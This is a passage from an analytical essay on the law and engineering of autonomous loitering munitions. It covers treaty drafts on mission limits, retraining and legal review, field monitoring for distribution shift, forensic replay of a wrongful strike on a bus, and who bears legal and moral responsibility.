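Limits of this kind have wide support in policy texts. The 2023 report of the GGE on LAWS called on states to limit target types, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's December 2025 draft added the number of engagements to that list. Scharre (2023) reads one paragraph of the American directive on autonomy in weapons as forbidding the Pentagon to field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". None of these texts sets a maximum area or flight time, so the commander still needs the calculation.

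Automatic cut-offs help enforce the limits, but the ICRC doesn't accept that a self-deactivation mechanism alone fulfils the duty to take precautions. The law may require an army to use a weapon that lets someone intervene before the strike, if doing so is feasible and would reduce the harm to civilians. For weapons that nobody can call back, the ICRC wants a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism and a backup that switches the weapon off. The munition would need both when its 30 minutes end.

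### Learning during a mission

All of these calculations assume that the chance of a wrongful attack per object stays the same as in the tests. That assumption fails if the network keeps learning in flight. If each munition adjusts its parameters after every object it detects, an army that launches a hundred of them will soon have a hundred different, untested recognisers in the air.

The versions produced by learning in flight may well be worse. People supply the correct labels during training but not in flight, so the munition would have to learn from its own output. If it gives a harvester a tank score of 0.93 and treats that as a confirmed tank, the update makes it score the next harvester even higher. An enemy who noticed this could also choose what the munition learns from.

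Engineers could try to test the learning procedure instead of a single network by running thousands of simulated missions with learning switched on and measuring the error rate at the end of each. This method is sound if the simulated missions resemble the real ones, but it is much more demanding because the simulator has to reproduce a whole sequence of experiences rather than a single scene. It is safer to save the pictures, retrain on the ground, test the result and then issue it to every unit. This takes longer, which is a problem if the enemy changes its camouflage every fortnight.

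The December draft of the GGE on LAWS proposed that states ensure a weapon cannot "significantly" change its own mission parameters, by real-time machine learning or in any other way, unless a human intervenes. The measure also covers changes that involve no learning, such as a munition extending its own search area when it finds nothing.

Two words in it are open to dispute. One is "significantly", which worried some participants in January 2026, according to the *CCW Report*, a record of the talks by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. In September, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked delegates to keep the assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters, and its version of that assurance does not include "significantly".

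The other term is "parameters". The munition's mission parameters are armoured vehicles, a marked area and 30 minutes. If its network learns in flight to give harvesters high scores, the munition will attack a different class of object even though these written parameters haven't changed. The reference to machine learning suggests that the drafters meant to cover this, but a state could argue that only the written settings count. On the last day of the September session, Türkiye stated for the record that the corresponding paragraph does not preclude autonomous functions within parameters that a human has already authorised, according to a United Nations transcript. This is reasonable for a frozen network, but for one that learns it would leave the loophole open unless "parameters" includes what the network classifies as a target.

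### Which changes need a fresh review

Developers also change weapons between missions, for example by retraining the recogniser, fitting a better camera or correcting a fault in the tracker. The ICRC holds that states must conduct a new legal review when a modification alters a weapon's function or affects its effects. Delegates in Geneva disagreed over how large a change has to be to require a new review.

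The December draft called for states to review modifications with a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. By September, delegations were debating the word "substantial". Mexico said it shared Belgium's and others' concerns about the word, according to the United Nations transcript. Mozambique thought "material" would be clearer, and the United Kingdom preferred it because lawyers who review weapons already use it. Some delegations wanted to delete the clause. Ukraine, Spain and Peru defended it, and Ukraine pointed out that reviewing a new weapon and reviewing a changed one are separate duties.

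"Material" is a better word than "significant" or "substantial" for judging changes to learning systems. The other two describe the size of a change, while "material", in its ordinary legal sense, means that the change could have altered the decision. This matters because a change that looks small can alter many of a learning system's individual decisions. The 8-bit versions of Rane's image classifiers, for example, kept almost the same accuracy but changed up to 4.1 per cent of the decisions. A lawyer who looked only at accuracy might call that insubstantial, but would need a list of the changed decisions to check whether any was a new attack on a lorry.

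However the legal threshold is worded, nobody knows the impact of a change until someone has tested it. Testing therefore has to follow every change, and the threshold should apply to the test results.

| Change | Tests | New legal review |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained recogniser | All trials, counted from zero | Yes |
| New camera or other sensor | All trials, with the new sensor | Yes |
| New processor or arithmetic software | Replays, especially of scores near 0.9 | If any attack decision changes |
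| New navigation software | Tests of all the parts together | If what it attacks, or where, changes |
| New theatre, same weapon | Trials with local vehicles, terrain and weather | Yes |

Navigation belongs in the table because Kwik and Van Engers (2021) warn in *Algorithmic fog of war* that functions which seem harmless can determine how the targeting functions perform. The same perception software may serve both navigation and targeting, so an update that improves navigation could also change how the munition scores a truck. Connecting the munition to a new reconnaissance drone could also create a system that nobody has reviewed, on the broad reading of the Geneva description that Sari gives in EJIL: Talk!.

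The need for a new review is easiest to miss when a weapon moves to a new theatre. All three versions of the Geneva clause concern modifications to the weapon, and an army that ships the same munition from dry farmland to a snowy coast has not modified it. The munition needs a new review because the first was based on a different intended use.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose each software update raises the rate of wrongful attacks by 5 per cent, and each time someone judges the increase insignificant. After 20 updates, the rate is about 2.7 times the original (1.05^20). Engineers should therefore compare every new version with the last one that lawyers reviewed, not the one it replaces.

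### Monitoring for distribution shift

Conditions can change when the weapon and the theatre do not. Crops grow, the enemy repaints its vehicles, and refugees start to use a road that was empty in spring. To notice such shifts, the army needs a record of every flight:

- the exact software version, the marked area, the time limit and the weather;
- each object's scores, its track, and any alarm from the detector of unfamiliar input;
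- the pictures behind every score near 0.9 and every permitted attack;
- how long each component took and when each message arrived;
- what the munition hit, according to a source other than the munition.

The munition's strike destroys its memory. If 40 of 100 munitions attack something and 60 come down unused, engineers who read only the recorders they recover will study only the 60 flights without an attack. The munition must therefore transmit its data before the strike or carry a recorder that survives the explosion. A commander may prefer the recorder, though it is heavier, because a transmission may reveal the munition's position.

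Engineers can look for shifts without knowing what each object was. Suppose 4 per cent of objects in the trials scored between 0.5 and 0.9, but 70 of the first 1,000 objects in the field did. Without a shift, the engineers would expect about 40, with a standard deviation of about six, so 70 is far outside the normal range. Objects seen on one flight tend to resemble one another, so the engineers should also check that the excess comes from many flights rather than one.

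Confident mistakes fall outside that middle band. If harvesters score 0.93 as tanks, the sign to look for is more reported tanks than expected. When the recogniser reports five an hour and other intelligence suggests two, someone should look at the pictures before the next launch. Other signs are more detector alarms, more crossings that confuse the tracker, and slower processing in hot weather.

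The commander should set the rule for suspending use before the first launch, before anyone depends on the weapon. Counting wrongful attacks is too slow to be the only test. If the rate rises tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 flights to 1 in 100, an army that flies five missions a day will wait 20 days on average for the first wrongful attack, which will probably kill someone. But daily checks of ten warning signs, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, will produce at least one false alarm on nearly 10 per cent of days if the signs are independent, and officers would soon learn to ignore the alarms. A workable rule might suspend launches when two unrelated signs appear together, and have people label a few hundred recent pictures when only one appears.

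A wrongful attack calls for a stronger response. At the approved rate, the chance of at least one wrongful attack in the first 100 flights is about 10 per cent, so a single case doesn't prove the rate wrong. But it does justify stopping launches in similar conditions until engineers know the cause, because every other munition has the same network. The chance of two or more is less than 0.5 per cent, so after a second case the approved rate is probably no longer accurate, and the army should stop using the munition everywhere.

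There is also a legal reason. According to the ICRC, activating an autonomous weapon without knowing which objects besides military vehicles could trigger a strike is an indiscriminate attack. An operator who launches again the day after an unexplained strike on a bus may therefore be carrying out an indiscriminate attack.

### Investigating an unexpected attack

Suppose the munition has struck a bus. Investigators first need to preserve the evidence, before anyone repairs, updates or reuses anything. They need the sensor data, the exact software version, any random number seeds, and the timing of every message inside the munition. They also need the operator's instructions, the reports the operator read, and a few unused munitions from the same batch, in case the fault lies in the hardware.

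They then replay the recording, both at its original speed and one picture at a time. A single replay can mislead them. Suppose the software permits an attack on the bus in 30 of 1,000 replays. An investigator who ran it once would most likely see no attack, and might conclude that the munition had worked properly and that someone had tampered with the record. The investigators should instead report that, under the laboratory's conditions, this recording leads to an attack about 3 per cent of the time, give or take about one percentage point. If the true share were only 1 per cent, they would need 299 replays for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one attack.

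They can also judge from this share how urgent the problem is. If all 1,000 replays end in an attack, any munition with this software would have struck the bus, and the whole stock is suspect. If only 30 do, timing or deliberate randomness probably played a part.

To find out which, the investigators change one thing at a time and repeat the replays.

| What the investigators change | Attacks on the bus in 1,000 replays |
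|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 |
| They edit the dust out of the pictures | 28 |
| They force the components to run in a fixed order | 0 |
| They edit out a tank that the bus had just passed | 0 |

Dust made little difference, since the gap between 28 and 30 could easily be due to chance. The attack required both the tank and a late message. When the message arrives on time, the tracker keeps the two vehicles apart even with the tank in view, and without the tank there are no high scores for the bus to inherit, so the investigators would be wrong to name either one as the sole cause. Conn (2025) writes more generally that because the components of such weapons are linked, an error in one may set off a chain of errors in others, and that each added component increases the complexity.

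The findings should state the limits of the replays. The processor in the laboratory may be cooler or less busy than the one in flight, so the chance on the day may not have been 3 per cent. Once a replay departs from what the munition did, the investigators need a simulator to continue, which makes their conclusions weaker.

Kwik and Van Engers distinguish between why a system moved to a place and why it attacked something there. Investigators of the bus strike need to ask both questions, and then ask why the people involved acted as they did. The operator may have drawn the area across a road that the approval excluded, or may never have received the restriction. Investigators should record what each person knew at launch separately from what they learned later, because attackers are judged legally on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

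Who investigates also matters. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS required "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations. According to the United Nations transcript, Peru said in September that it could accept the phrase without "internal", and Ukraine argued that the duty does not lie exclusively within a state's own jurisdiction. An internal team has access to secret software that outsiders may never see, but it works for the organisation that approved the weapon. If the army keeps the recording and the software version, an outside expert with security clearance can at least rerun the replays.

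### What people could have foreseen

Whether anyone is held responsible for the strike on the bus depends first on what people could have foreseen, and that depends on how narrowly one describes the event. Although nobody could have foreseen that the munition would strike this bus at 14.10, anyone who had read the test report could have foreseen that it would sometimes confuse vehicles that cross paths, and would hit civilian vehicles at roughly the rate the report gave.

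It is disputed whether foreseeing an error rate is enough. The ICRC says that people can predict the performance of complex swarms only as probability distributions, and finds it hard to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects on that basis. It concludes that such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature. Gunners also work with probability distributions, and the law accepts this, but their distributions are easier to trust because the spread of shells depends on physics that stays the same from one valley to the next. A swarm's error rate may change with the vehicles, the weather and the enemy's behaviour. A well-supported error rate seems to me a fair basis for judgement when the munition is used in tested conditions, but the commander would have no rate to rely on over snow.

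### What the law requires for blame

Under the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, a war crime normally requires intent and knowledge. If the crime involves a consequence such as a death, the accused must have meant to cause it or known that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events". An operator who launches one munition with a 2 per cent chance of a wrongful attack is very unlikely to meet that test. A general who orders 100 such missions knows that at least one wrongful attack is very likely, but still does not mean to attack civilians.

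Courts have differed on whether taking a risk is enough for criminal liability. In the *Galić* case in 2003, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could suffice for the crime of attacking civilians. In the *Bemba* case in 2009, judges of the International Criminal Court read the Rome Statute's general rule on intent as excluding mere acceptance of a risk. Whether a launch is a crime could therefore depend on which court hears the case.

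The separate doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. It fits autonomous munitions badly, because a munition has no state of mind and commits no crime for a commander to prevent. It applies when a human subordinate commits a crime, for example by deliberately launching munitions at a civilian convoy. A general who reads two reports of strikes on harvesters and orders more launches over the same fields would be directly accountable for that order.

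State responsibility doesn't generally depend on anyone's intent. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do and must pay compensation, if the case demands it, when it violates the protocol or the Geneva Conventions. This is the most promising route to compensation for the families of the passengers, but it still requires a violation. If the army tested carefully, kept to the approval and took every feasible precaution, it may have broken no rule, and any payment would be voluntary. States could cover such cases by agreeing to compensate victims of wrongful attacks regardless of fault, as many legal systems do for dangerous activities in peacetime.

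### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the problem would arise under any court's rules. Andreas Matthias, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), starts from the idea that people are responsible for a machine only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine meets that condition. But a machine that learns can change the rules it acts on in ways its maker can't predict. Nobody then has enough control to be fairly blamed for the harm it does.

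Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow argues that a war is just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Programmers can't justly be held responsible if they warned of the weapon's limits and it then made choices they neither intended nor could foresee. Nor can the commander, if orders don't determine which targets the weapon picks. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

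The munition is a weaker case than either philosopher had in mind. Its network is frozen, so it does not change its rules in flight, and it has no reasons of its own for choosing a bus. But a milder version of the argument still applies, because nobody wrote the rule the network uses to score vehicles or selected the bus.

The usual reply is that people are responsible for what they knowingly did, which was to release a weapon whose behaviour was uncertain. A driver who takes a van with worn brakes through a town doesn't know which pedestrian it will hit, but courts don't excuse the driver for that. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS takes the same position, stating that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and applies across the weapon's life cycle. According to the United Nations transcript of the September debate, the legal adviser to an organisation called IHLYI added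 that private designers, programmers and testers might also be individually responsible if their conduct meets the legal standard.

This reply works well for the munition. People chose the area, the time and the threshold, knew the error rate, and could have used something else. It works less well when many people each contribute a little. The engineers reported the crossing problem, the testers measured it, the lawyers excluded busy roads, and the operator launched over a track that was usually empty. Each of them did the job properly, but the weapon still struck the bus, much as a munition can fail when every component meets its specification. One remedy is to have a named officer sign for the remaining risk before the weapon enters service, with the error rate and the evidence attached. That officer would answer for whether accepting the risk was reasonable, which is narrower than answering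 for the deaths. Someone who shares Sparrow's view could fairly say that part of the responsibility gap remains, though the same part remains when a well-made shell goes astray, which most people call an accident.

If people answer for risks they knew about, an army might protect its officers by testing less and recording less. The reply therefore works only if the law treats avoidable ignorance as a fault. The ICRC's position on launching a weapon without knowing what could trigger a strike does this by making the failure to test a reason for blame.
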